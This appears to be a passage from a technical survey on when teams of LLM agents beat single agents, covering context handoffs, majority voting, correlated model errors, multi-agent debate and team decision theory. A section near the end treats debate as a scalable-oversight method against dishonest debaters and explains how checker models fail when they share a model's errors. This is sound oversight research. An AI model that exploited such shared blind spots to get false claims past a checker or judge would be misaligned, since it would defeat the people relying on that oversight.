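One agent should therefore handle ledgers of up to 21 transactions, and from 22 a chain of one-transaction agents does better. Handing over after every transaction is wasteful, though. On a long ledger the best number of transactions per agent is about $\sqrt{2h/(\lambda k)}$, or 4.5. The model gives these chances of a ledger without errors:

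| Transactions | One agent throughout | Fresh agent every transaction | Fresh agent every five transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 22 | 51.7% | 52.2% | 68% |
| 50 | 6% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 5% | 16% |

With five transactions per agent, dividing the work already gives slightly better results at ten transactions. The table doesn't show that the work needs several agents with different roles, because in this model a single agent that writes a summary, clears its context and continues from the summary is the same system. Anchan and Sen point to a method by Sun and colleagues that works this way.

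### The ledger experiment

Anchan and Sen then measured the curve and the handoff cost on real runs of gpt-oss-20b. In each run, the agent tracks the balance of a ledger that starts at 50,000. Some entries release a hold or reverse a payment identified only by its number, so the agent has to find the amount three to twelve transactions back. A short program could compute every balance exactly, so the Bayes risk is zero and every failure is excess risk.

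The single agent worked through each ledger in one growing conversation. In the divided system, a new agent took over after every five transactions, using a note from the previous agent that listed the balance, the open holds and the last twelve amounts. The single agent's failure rate per transaction rose from 2.7 percent with under 2,000 tokens of context to 71 percent with over 36,000. In separate runs on 100 other ledgers, the model did the same five transactions once from the full history and once from a note. The estimated loss from the handoff was 0.036.

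Anchan and Sen used the curve and the handoff penalty to calculate that dividing the work should start to give better results at a depth of 10 transactions. They compared the two systems on 100 ledgers at each of three greater depths. The figures below leave out percentage fees, because an error in the balance makes the fee calculated from it wrong too.

| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Divided, predicted | Divided, observed |
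|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The divided system did better than the single agent at all three depths. It also got the final balance right more often, on 64, 18 and 10 ledgers, compared with 49, 4 and 0 for the single agent.

The experiment did not test the crossover, because it included no ledgers of 5 or 10 transactions, where the single agent should do as well or better. The uncertainty range for the predicted crossover is 6 to 27 transactions. The interval for the loss from a handoff runs from −0.10 to 0.18, so the data don't show that a handoff reduces performance on this task.

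The two sets of predictions also deserve different weight. The failure curve comes from 17,000 single-agent steps, exactly the number in 100 ledgers of each depth. The single-agent predictions therefore largely summarise the runs they are compared with. The predictions for the divided system are the real test because they were made without any of its results. Even so, Anchan and Sen settled the details of the analysis after all the runs had finished.

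Both systems had the same limit of 512 generated tokens per transaction, but the handoff notes did not count toward it. At 20 transactions, the divided system generated twice as many tokens as the single agent (1,611 against 806), and at 100 the totals were about equal. However, the single agent had to reread its history at every step, so at 100 transactions it processed ten times as much input as the divided system. The study covers one small model at a low reasoning setting and never varied the number of transactions per agent. Every agent had the same job, so the results are evidence for clearing the context, not for adding planners or critics.

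Tran and Kiela (2026), who argue for single agents, also saw the ranking reverse when they corrupted the context heavily.

### Context reduction and lost information

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, describe the same trade-off in terms of information. In their notation, $M$ is the full context of one agent, $m$ is the message it passes on, $Y$ is what the next agent has to work out, and $X$ is the next agent's own instructions. The entropy $H(M \mid m)$ is the average number of bits of the context that remain unknown to someone who has read the message. Dividing the work helps, in their account, when

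$$H(M \mid m) \;>\; \beta\,\Delta(m), \qquad \Delta(m) = I(M; Y \mid X) - I(m; Y \mid X).$$

The left side is how much context the message removes. The relay loss $\Delta(m)$ is the part of that removed context that the next agent needed. The weight $\beta$ represents the ability of the next agent's model. A strong model can find what it needs in a long context, so it gains little from a shorter one and loses more when something useful is missing.

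The inequality follows from how Yu and colleagues score a message. The score is $I(M;m) - \beta\, I(m;Y \mid X)$, and lower is better. A single agent corresponds to passing on everything, $m = M$, which scores $H(M) - \beta\, I(M;Y \mid X)$. Subtracting the first score from the second leaves $H(M \mid m) - \beta\,\Delta(m)$, where $\Delta(m)$ is the useful information lost. This loss can't exceed the total information removed, $H(M \mid m)$, so the inequality can fail only if $\beta$ is greater than 1. The theorem is therefore about the score, and only experiments can show whether accuracy follows it. There is reason to doubt that it does, because $H(M \mid m)$ counts every removed bit as an equal benefit, whether or not that bit would have confused the next agent.

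The experiments use five benchmarks. The tasks are household chores in a text world (ALFWorld), compiling tables of facts (WideSearch), planning itineraries (TravelPlanner), simulated online shopping (WebShop), and work in simulated office software (WorkBench). Yu and colleagues compared a team with a single agent that followed the same plan but kept the whole history in its context, so the two differed only in the information available at each stage. The table gives the team's lead in percentage points, with the weakest model on the left. TravelPlanner appears twice because it has separate scores for common sense and for hard constraints such as the total budget.

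| Task | What the next agent needs | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | The object's location | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
| WideSearch | Almost nothing | +7.9 | +6.3 | +2.8 |
| TravelPlanner, common sense | Mostly local details | +1.1 | +18.3 | +2.8 |
| WebShop | Prices and product details | +8.0 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
| TravelPlanner, hard constraints | The whole itinerary | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |
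| WorkBench | Exact identifiers and times | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |

The team beat the baseline on every task where a short message was enough, but with the strongest model it lost on all the others. The choice of baseline also makes the team look better. On ALFWorld with Qwen3.5-27B, an ordinary single agent that made its own plan succeeded 90.3 percent of the time, compared with 89.5 percent for the team. With Qwen2.5-7B, the team succeeded 54.5 percent of the time, compared with 36.6 percent for the single agent.

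Yu and colleagues inferred $\beta$ rather than measuring it. They called it a "qualitative capability parameter" and assumed that it rises from the weakest model to the strongest. They also used the structure of each task to judge how much a sufficient message would have to contain. One can therefore always explain a result afterward by supposing that $\beta$ was small if the team won or large if it lost. The results fit the account, but they don't test the inequality as a numerical prediction. Such a test would require estimating $\beta$ on some tasks and using the estimate to predict results on others.

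Yu and colleagues also tested relay loss directly by deleting useful facts from the messages and leaving everything else unchanged. On ALFWorld, success fell by 1.5 points for each of the two weaker models and by 5.2 for the strongest, which is consistent with a rising $\beta$. On WebShop the order was reversed, with drops of 7.8 points for GPT-4o-mini and 1.0 for the strongest model.

### Depth, width and a million steps

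Tang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that the benefit of a team grows with the difficulty of the task. They measure difficulty by depth, the number of steps in sequence, and width, the range of abilities that each step needs. In the version of their formulas that Anchan and Sen take to be the intended one, an agent completes a step of width $w$ with probability $\sigma = u^w$, and a single agent completes $d$ steps with probability $\sigma^d$. In the team, $N$ agents try every step, and a selector picks out a correct answer with probability $r$ if there is one. The team's chance of success is

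$$\big[\,r\,\big(1 - (1-\sigma)^N\big)\big]^d.$$

If $u = 0.95$, $w = 2$, $N = 3$ and $r = 0.98$, a single agent completes a step with probability 0.90 and the team with probability 0.98. Over 10 steps, the single agent has a 36 percent chance of success and the team has an 81 percent chance. Over 50 steps, the chances are 0.6 percent and 35 percent. The ratio of the team's chance to the single agent's grows without limit as steps are added, because a small advantage at each step compounds.

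But the team makes three attempts at every step and the single agent makes one. Tang and colleagues don't consider what the single agent could do with three times as much computation. They also assume that the agents' errors are independent. No agent in the model loses accuracy in a long context, and none receives a summary. The result therefore concerns the value of extra attempts and has little bearing on whether to divide a task into parts.

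In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) divided a Towers of Hanoi puzzle among LLM agents. The puzzle requires moving a stack of discs between pegs one disc at a time, and their system solved it in more than a million moves without a mistake. Each agent handled a single move, and several agents voted on each move.

Over a million steps, even a failure rate of one in a million per step leaves only a 37 percent chance of a perfect run. Voting lowered the error rate per move, but the handoffs had to be almost as reliable. With $L$ steps and a failure rate of $h$ per handoff, the chance of success can't exceed $e^{-(L-1)h}$, however accurate the voting is. Meyerson and colleagues avoided this problem by passing on the exact position of every disc instead of a summary. The complete position is short and contains everything the next move depends on.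 Few office or research tasks have a state this easy to write down.

### The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

The largest reported success of divided work is in mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days, with occasional directions from one researcher. They generated about six billion tokens and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. The mathematics was already in print, so the difficulty was entirely computational.

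Several early attempts by teams failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of all the statements and shows which ones are ready to prove. An agent could then look up what it needed in the shared record instead of relying on its own context or another agent's summary.

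Dividing the work saved time. At 100 tokens per second, a single agent would take almost two years to generate six billion tokens. It would also have to clear its context many times, so it would need notes or a shared record as much as the team did. It is unknown whether such an agent could have finished the proof, because Anthropic did not mention a single-agent control in its account of the September project.

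In the later run described by Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 1,000 agents worked without Prove2Me or a researcher to direct them. They used a third as many output tokens as the September team and produced a proof one-seventh as long. But they also had a newer model and 47 lemmas from the first proof, so we can't tell from these differences how much the larger team contributed.

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, included a control without communication. They asked agents to write the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with a given accuracy. Four agents that shared a directory got it down to 1,957 bytes, while the best of four separate agents reached 3,160. The shared files contained work that the other agents could build on, but no outside evidence about the task. Park and colleagues add that separate agents may do better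 when computation is scarce or progress is hard to measure.

A single agent can also reduce its excess risk by reasoning for longer. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compares teams with single agents on a coding benchmark, using GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each at medium and maximum reasoning effort. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents. Their scores differed significantly from the single agents' in only one of the four comparisons, GPT 6 Sol at medium effort.

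## The case for repeated attempts, votes and debate

A developer can also use extra computation by asking several copies of a model the same question and taking the most common answer. The copies may first read one another's answers and argue before they vote. Several copies often do better than one, even though they all read the same question. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on questions from seven benchmarks. A single copy was right 62 percent of the time on average, and a majority vote of five copies was right 72 percent.

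### What a vote removes

This gain doesn't contradict Proposition 6. An LLM's output is partly random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. A vote over many samples returns the answer the model gives most often, which removes most of this sampling noise. The vote adds no evidence about the target, because every sample comes from the same question and the same model.

The proof of Proposition 6 allows for random draws, so the limit applies to the winner of a vote as well as to a single sample. Voting can therefore lower only the excess risk.

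Suppose a model answers a set of two-option questions. On 70 percent of them, it samples the right answer with probability 0.8, and on the other 30 percent, with probability 0.3. One sample is then right 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 65 percent of the time. The last column of the table gives the score a vote would reach if each sample were right with probability 0.65 on every question.

| Votes | Easier questions | Harder questions | All questions | If every question were at 0.65 |
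|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 30.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 21.6% | 69.2% | 71.8% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 16.3% | 70.8% | 76.5% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 9.9% | 71.6% | 82.8% |
| 101 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 70.0% | 99.9% |

The vote's accuracy peaks at nine samples and then falls slightly. In a small vote, the right answer still wins some of the harder questions by chance, but this happens less often as the vote grows. With more and more samples, accuracy approaches 70 percent, which a single call would match if it always gave the model's most likely answer.

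It is hard to get a model's most likely answer from a single call when the model reasons before it answers. At temperature zero, the model picks the most likely next token at each step. But many lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer, and the most likely single line may not lead to the most likely answer. Voting over repeated attempts is a practical way to find the answer that most lines of reasoning reach.

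The 70 percent is a limit on voting and may be far from the Bayes limit. If logic alone can settle the questions, the Bayes limit is zero errors. A larger vote can't remove the remaining errors, because the model's most common answer to the harder questions is wrong.

### The jury theorem and its assumptions

The classic argument for voting is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives it in modern form. Voters choose between two options, and each voter is right with the same probability $p$, above one half, independently of the others. The chance of a correct majority then rises with the number of voters (counting odd numbers only) and approaches one. The limit follows from the law of large numbers, because the share of correct votes settles at $p$, which is more than half.

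The last column of the table gives the theorem's prediction for $p = 0.65$, which is far too high for the mixed set because the samples are not independent. A wrong first sample makes it more likely that the question is one of the harder ones, so the chance that the second sample is also wrong rises from 0.35 to 0.5. We can restore independence by considering one question at a time, but then the theorem requires the model to be right more than half the time on every question, and on the harder ones it isn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a general tension. Independence is plausible only after we fix everything that influences several voters at once, and some of the situations we must then consider mislead most voters.

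In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, Dietrich and List (2002) adapt the Condorcet jury theorem to jurors who share evidence. The jurors vote independently given the evidence, and whatever it is, each has a better than even chance of matching its ideal reading. As the jury grows, the majority vote approaches that ideal reading, so its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually below one.

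In the patch example, the ideal reading is to side with the majority of the three tests. If each reader does so with probability 0.8, one reader has an error rate of 0.262, a vote of five has 0.150, and a vote of eleven has 0.113. No number of readers gets below 0.104, which is also the limit in Proposition 6. Reaching that limit depends on the condition about individual jurors. If most readers misjudge split logs, perhaps because they give a single pass too much weight, adding readers makes the vote wrong on most split logs, and its error rate approaches 0.392.

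### How much models' errors overlap

A formula from survey statistics converts correlation into an effective number of votes. If $n$ voters have an average correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. In the mixed set of questions, $\rho$ is 0.23, so nine samples are worth 3.2 votes and no number of samples is worth more than 4.3. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same limit from the variance of the share of correct votes. With independent voters the variance shrinks to zero as the group grows, but with correlated ones it approaches $p(1-p)\rho$.

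Developers often hope to avoid shared errors by polling different models. Such models may also provide different evidence, which is a separate advantage. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth 2.2 independent votes. Independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94 percent accuracy, but the panel reached 72.0 percent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9 percent of the time.

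*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 15 models that answered multiple-choice questions. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but a vote can't identify which one.

| Test | Models voting | Vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
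| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the better explanation (AlphaNLI) | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

Comparing the vote with the best single model sets a high bar, because a user may not know beforehand which model is best. On the first test, the nine models averaged 67.5 percent, so the vote beat a randomly picked model by 4.5 points on average. Kohli also treated the most common label among 100 people as the right answer, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings that the models agreed on but most of those people did not choose.

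*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates sampling noise from shared error in small models' rough estimates of numerical quantities. Once the average error on each question is removed, the correlation between two draws is close to zero, between −0.010 and 0.032. Across questions, draws from different models correlate at 0.59, so 30 such draws are worth only 1.65 independent ones. Averaging can cancel the error that varies from draw to draw, but not the models' shared tendency to miss the same quantities in the same direction.

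Even a modest correlation matters when one model checks another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models that accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$. The chance that both accept the same false claim is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two models accept 10 and 5 percent of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 0.5 percent of false claims. With a correlation of 0.25, about the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured between models' text answers, both will accept 2.1 percent. Choosing models from different families helped little. In one set of tests that used the models' internal activity instead of their text, it cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. The models' individual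 error rates mattered at least as much.

### Why debate may leave beliefs where they were

In the usual form of multi-agent debate, each copy of a model first answers alone, then reads the others' answers and reasoning and answers again. After a fixed number of rounds, the copies vote. Choi and colleagues asked how much of the gain comes from the discussion and how much from the vote.

In their model, a question has $K$ possible answers, and answer 1 is right. An agent's belief is a list of positive numbers $\alpha^{(1)}, \ldots, \alpha^{(K)}$, one for each answer. To respond, the agent draws a set of answer probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with these numbers as its parameters, and then draws an answer from those probabilities. (A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to one.) On average, the agent gives the right answer with probability

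$$p = \frac{\alpha^{(1)}}{S}, \qquad S = \alpha^{(1)} + \cdots + \alpha^{(K)}.$$

The agent works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each answer. After reading the $n$ answers from the previous round, its own among them, it adds one ball for each. If $c$ of those answers were right, its new belief in the right answer is

$$p' = \frac{\alpha^{(1)} + c}{S + n}.$$

The expected value of $c$ is $n\bar p$, where $\bar p$ is the average belief in the right answer among the agents it reads. The theorem has a symmetry condition, $\bar p = p$, which requires the agent's own belief to equal that average. Since $\alpha^{(1)} = Sp$, it follows that

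$$\mathbb{E}[p'] = \frac{Sp + np}{S + n} = p.$$

A martingale is a process whose expected next value always equals its present value. In debate, this means a round may move an agent towards the truth or away from it, but the two effects cancel on average.

The symmetry condition holds when identical agents all read one another, because they then have the same beliefs in every round. It can fail when some agents read more than others. In an example from Choi and colleagues, three agents stand in a line and read only their neighbours. They start with equal beliefs, but after one round their beliefs in the right answer can be 1/2, 2/5 and 1/4. The middle agent's belief is then no longer the average.

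The theorem concerns one agent's belief, and debate can still change the accuracy of the final vote. With five identical agents, two possible answers and $\alpha = (4, 1)$, each agent is right with probability 0.8, and an immediate vote is right 94.2 percent of the time. After one round of debate, each agent is still right 80 percent of the time on average, but a vote is right only 92.0 percent of the time. All five agents have seen the same answers and moved in the same direction, so they are more likely to be wrong together. If each agent starts with a 0.2 probability of being right, debate slightly raises the vote's accuracy for the same reason.

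Choi and colleagues then compared voting with debate among five copies of a model. In the debates, every agent read every other agent's responses. These scores are averages over the seven benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

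Voting scored higher than two rounds of debate, even though the debate produced three times as many answers. But for Qwen, the whole lead comes from one benchmark, simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99 percent and two rounds of debate scored 76. On the other six benchmarks, both averaged about 73 percent. The Llama results are stronger evidence for voting, which beat two rounds of debate on five of the seven benchmarks.

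The model also leaves out the arguments behind the answers. Its agents only count answers, so a flawless proof has the same effect as a guess. A Bayes decision maker would not count them, because the other agents' answers are garblings of a question it has already read. An LLM that has misread the question could learn from a good argument, and the replies to the theorem mostly try to use this.

### Replies that drop an assumption

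*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that every answer counts equally. Each agent gives its answer a confidence score from 0 to 10, which the other agents take into account. Suppose 60 percent of the answers are right, and right answers average a confidence of 8 and wrong ones 4. The right answers then have 4.8 / 6.4 = 75 percent of the total weight, so belief in the right answer tends to rise from 60 percent. The method's theorem assumes that confident answers are more often right. On a question where the model is more confident when it is wrong, the same weighting would push the agents towards the wrong answer.

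The second change drops the assumption that the debate starts from random samples. It draws ten candidate answers and picks the five that differ most from one another. The agents then update as before, so the martingale still holds from that starting point. The change helps if debates with more distinct answers are more likely to succeed. The supporting proposition assumes they are, but this can be false on an easy question, where the selection may replace right answers with rare wrong ones.

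With both changes, debate averaged 75.1 percent over eight sets of questions for Qwen2.5-7B, against 72.6 percent for a vote. For Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were 70.6 and 68.1 percent. However, Zhu and colleagues trained the debaters to express and use confidence, and apparently did not train the voters. A better control is a debate whose agents started from the same diverse answers and learned to pick the best one without a reward for well-judged confidence. That debate scored 73.1 percent for Qwen and 69.3 percent for Llama, so the confidence training accounts for a gain of one to two points.

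Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, keep the symmetry condition but drop the assumption that agents learn only from counts. After reading the debate, each agent also adds balls according to its own critique of the arguments. Let $m$ be the number of balls it adds in this way and $b$ the expected number that go to the right answer. The critique has an advantage of $\delta = b - mp$, which is positive if it favours the right answer more than the agent already did. Each round then raises the expected belief by

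$$\frac{\delta}{S + m + wn},$$

where $w$ is the weight of each answer the agent reads.

If $S = 10$, $p = 0.6$, $m = 2$ and $b = 1.6$, the advantage is 0.4. With five answers of weight 1, the first round raises the expected belief by 0.024. If the advantage stays the same, the second round raises it by only 0.017, because the urn is fuller. The agents also become more alike as they read the same material, which weakens the final vote. These effects would explain why debates often improve for a round or two and then stall.

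Liu and colleagues try to produce a positive $\delta$ by showing a model two of its own solutions to a mathematics problem, often with different answers, and rewarding it for reaching the right one. They report that debates among the trained models improve consistently. The single model also improves, so better debate scores alone don't measure how much the discussion contributed.

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, replace the symmetric exchange, in which every agent reads every other, with a leader that first answers alone. The leader stops if the probabilities it gave to the tokens of its answer indicate high confidence. Otherwise it consults one peer at a time, beginning with a critic. The symmetry condition generally fails for such a leader, so the proof that debate is neutral no longer applies, but this does not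 prove that debate helps. To prove a gain, they assume that seeing a correct answer from a peer raises the leader's accuracy by at least $\delta$, and that the leader does no worse when no peer is correct. If the leader is uncertain on 30 percent of questions, a consulted peer is correct on half of these, and $\delta$ is 0.2, accuracy rises by at least 3 percentage points.

On 500 mathematics problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 80.0 percent alone, 74.8 percent with ordinary debate, 86.4 percent with a vote of seven and 87.2 percent with the adaptive method. The adaptive method beat voting by only 0.8 percentage points, but it used about a fifth as many tokens. With GPT-4.1 mini, the four scores were between 73.0 and 74.2 percent.

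Yoa and colleagues also discuss a theorem by Hu and colleagues (2025) in which debate can beat the initial vote. The theorem assumes that the agents' responses are independent given a hidden concept, so each response counts as separate evidence about that concept. If at least one response clearly fits the true concept, further rounds can amplify that response. The measured overlap between models' errors casts doubt on the independence assumption, since several agents may support a false concept for the same reason.

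### Debate before a limited judge

*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes another form of debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who could not work out the answer alone. The debaters don't vote and need not agree. The judge may have all the evidence but too little time or skill to use it.

Suppose two debaters disagree about the final balance of a ledger with 1,000 transactions, and the judge has time to check only one. Each debater first states the balance after transaction 500. If they disagree there, they diverged in the first half; otherwise they diverged in the second. They then split that half in the same way. After about ten rounds, they agree on the balance before one transaction and disagree on the balance after it. The judge checks that transaction and knows who is wrong. The debate did not lower the Bayes risk, which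 was already zero because the ledger contained the answer from the start, but it removed the judge's excess risk.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei use complexity theory to describe how much debate can help a judge who can take only a limited number of steps. Working from a single written argument, the judge can settle questions whose answers have short proofs, a class called NP. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Most researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. In a small experiment, the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 percent with random pixels to 88.9 percent when two debaters who saw the whole image chose which pixels to reveal.

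Perfect play may require far more computation than any real system has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater can win with a moderate number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent that uses vastly more. But finding the flaw in a long argument can still take too much computation. An honest debater can recompute every balance in the ledger, but when an argument has thousands of uncertain steps, it may know that the conclusion is wrong without being able to locate the faulty step. The judge then has nothing definite to check.

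Debate also depends on the two sides making different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues include it among the oversight methods that fail when a model and its checker share an error. If both debaters misread a transaction in the same way, they state the same wrong balance, so the judge never looks at that transaction.

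## When agents hold different evidence

All the copies in a vote or a debate read the same question, so they can remove only excess risk. A role that reads something the others can't may do more. If the critic on the patch team can open a bug tracker that the other agents can't, its message may carry evidence missing from the shared file, and the team's error rate may fall below $V(B)$. Proposition 6 still holds if its central decision maker sees the bug tracker too.

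### One loss and separate observations

Team decision theory studies groups whose members hold different evidence. Radner and Marschak circulated *Team Decision Problems* as a discussion paper in 1955, published it in 1962, and followed it with a book in 1972.

Ho and Chu (1972), in *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems*, give the problem a general form. Member $i$ receives information $z_i$ and takes the action $u_i = \gamma_i(z_i)$, where $\gamma_i$ is its decision rule. With a common loss that depends on all the actions and on the target $Y$, the team looks for the rules that minimise

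$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\gamma_1(z_1), \ldots, \gamma_N(z_N), Y)\big].$$

The members can agree on the rules in advance, but each must then apply its own rule to its own information.

Suppose two agents each see a different toss of a fair coin, recorded as 0 or 1, and must determine whether the sum of the two bits is odd (the parity of the bits). An agent that sees only its own bit is wrong half the time, because the other bit is equally likely to make the sum odd or even. If the first agent sends its bit to the second, the second can add them and is never wrong. The team then does far better than either agent alone, but only as well as a central decision maker who holds both bits.

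Even if the agents can't exchange bits, they can still do better than guessing. Suppose each agent votes "odd" or "even", and the system answers "odd" only if both vote "odd". Under the best joint rule, the first agent votes "odd" when it holds a 1, and the second votes "odd" when it holds a 0. The system is then wrong only when the first bit is 0 and the second is 1, an error rate of 1/4. Each vote alone is no better than a coin toss, so an agent trying only to make its own best guess would have no reason to choose this rule.

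Now suppose both agents always vote "even". The system then always answers "even" and is wrong half the time. Neither agent can improve the result by changing only its own rule, because the other's vote already determines the answer. Ho and Chu call such rules "member-by-member optimal" and point out that this property is necessary but not sufficient for the best joint rule. A developer who improves one agent's prompt at a time, keeping the others fixed, can get stuck in the same way.

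Radner found conditions that rule out this problem. As Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues (2015) explain in *On the Existence of Optimal Policies*, his result covers a class of teams in which no member's action affects what another observes and the loss is smooth and strictly convex. If the loss is also quadratic and all the uncertain quantities are jointly normal, the best rules are linear.

Averaging the agents' best guesses isn't the best way to combine their evidence, even in the simplest linear case. Suppose two agents measure an unknown quantity with mean 0 and variance 1, and each measurement has independent noise of variance 1. An agent on its own should halve its measurement, which gives a mean squared error of 0.5. Averaging the two agents' estimates reduces the error to 0.375. Adding the raw measurements and dividing by three reduces it to 0.333, the lowest error that a centre seeing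 both measurements can achieve. Averaging does worse because each agent has already used the prior to pull its estimate towards zero, so the average counts the prior twice.

In most LLM teams, one agent's action affects what another reads. Ho and Chu extend Radner's linear result to teams where anyone affected by another member's action also knows everything that member knew, an information structure they call "partially nested". The later member can work out the earlier one's action from the agreed rule, so seeing the action gives it no new information. An LLM team comes close to this condition if every handoff includes the sender's complete context, but generally doesn't meet it if the sender passes on only a summary.

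### Why private signals make design hard

Witsenhausen (1968), in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, showed how different the best rules can be when the later decision maker lacks the earlier one's information. A quantity $x_0$ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The first controller sees $x_0$ exactly and can shift it by $u_1$, at a cost of $k^2u_1^2$. The second sees the shifted value $x_1 = x_0 + u_1$ only through noise of variance 1. It can subtract any amount $u_2$ for free, and the team pays the square of whatever is left. The expected loss is

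$$\mathbb{E}\big[k^2u_1^2 + (x_1 - u_2)^2\big].$$

Take $k = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 10$. If the first controller leaves $x_0$ alone, the second controller's estimate is off by about the size of the noise, and the loss is 0.99. If the first controller removes $x_0$ entirely, the loss is 1. No pair of linear rules has a loss below 0.99.

Witsenhausen instead had the first controller move every positive value to +10 and every negative value to −10, which adds an average of 0.404 to the loss. The move also communicates the original value's sign to the second controller, which only has to tell +10 from −10. It can do this almost perfectly through noise of that size, so the total loss stays at about 0.404.

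Witsenhausen proved that a best pair of rules exists but could not find it, and Gupta and colleagues reported in 2015 that its explicit form was still unknown. A centre that remembered $x_0$ could wait until the second stage, subtract it without penalty and have no loss. The difficulty also depends on the loss function. Başar's *Variations on the Theme of the Witsenhausen Counterexample* shows that linear rules can be optimal for some objectives and not for others, even when the information is divided in the same way.

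Witsenhausen expected problems of this kind wherever a controller has limited memory or separate stations communicate over slow or noisy links. An agent that clears its context and continues from a short note has limited memory in the same sense. Ao and colleagues cite the counterexample to explain why one of their results covers only common evidence. With common evidence, designing a network reduces to choosing which message about the shared signal reaches the final stage, but when agents have private signals, the designer has to find all their rules together.

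Finding those rules can be hard even for small teams. *Intractable Problems in Control Theory* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1986) considers two agents who each observe a number from 1 to $N$ and choose one of $M$ actions. A table gives the loss for each combination of observations and actions. With $N = 10$ and $M = 3$, a centre that sees both numbers only has to compare 900 entries, 9 pairs of actions for each of the 100 pairs of observations. The separate agents have $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, pairs of rules to choose from.

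The general problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for all cases would also solve a large family of problems for which no fast method is known. Particular cases may still be solvable by better methods than trying every pair. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that a version of Witsenhausen's problem with whole numbers is also NP-complete. These results concern finding the best joint rule, and a team that happens to find a good rule can apply it quickly.

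### When another signal lowers the loss

An ideal decision maker can't lose by receiving another signal, because it can ignore it. Whether the signal helps depends on the loss function. David Blackwell's theorem, from the early 1950s, identifies the comparisons between signals that hold for every loss function. Let $S$ and $T$ be two signals about the same target. The theorem makes these statements equivalent:

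- Someone who holds $S$ could use it, with added randomness, to produce a signal that has the same probabilities as $T$ for each value of the target.
- Every Bayes decision maker does at least as well with $S$ as with $T$, whatever the loss function.

The simulation argument proves that the first statement implies the second. The converse is harder to prove. It requires showing that if no such procedure turns $S$ into $T$, then $T$ is the better signal for some decision.

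The usual patch test is right 80 percent of the time, while a more cautious test fails half of all faulty patches and never fails a sound one. If both kinds of error have equal losses, the usual test has an error rate of 0.2 and the cautious one 0.25. But if rejecting a sound patch has a loss of 5 instead of 1, a failure on the usual test no longer justifies rejection. The best policy with that test is then to accept every patch, for an expected loss of 0.5. The cautious test's expected loss stays at 0.25 because it never fails a sound patch. Neither test is a garbling of the other, and most pairs of signals can't be ranked for every purpose.

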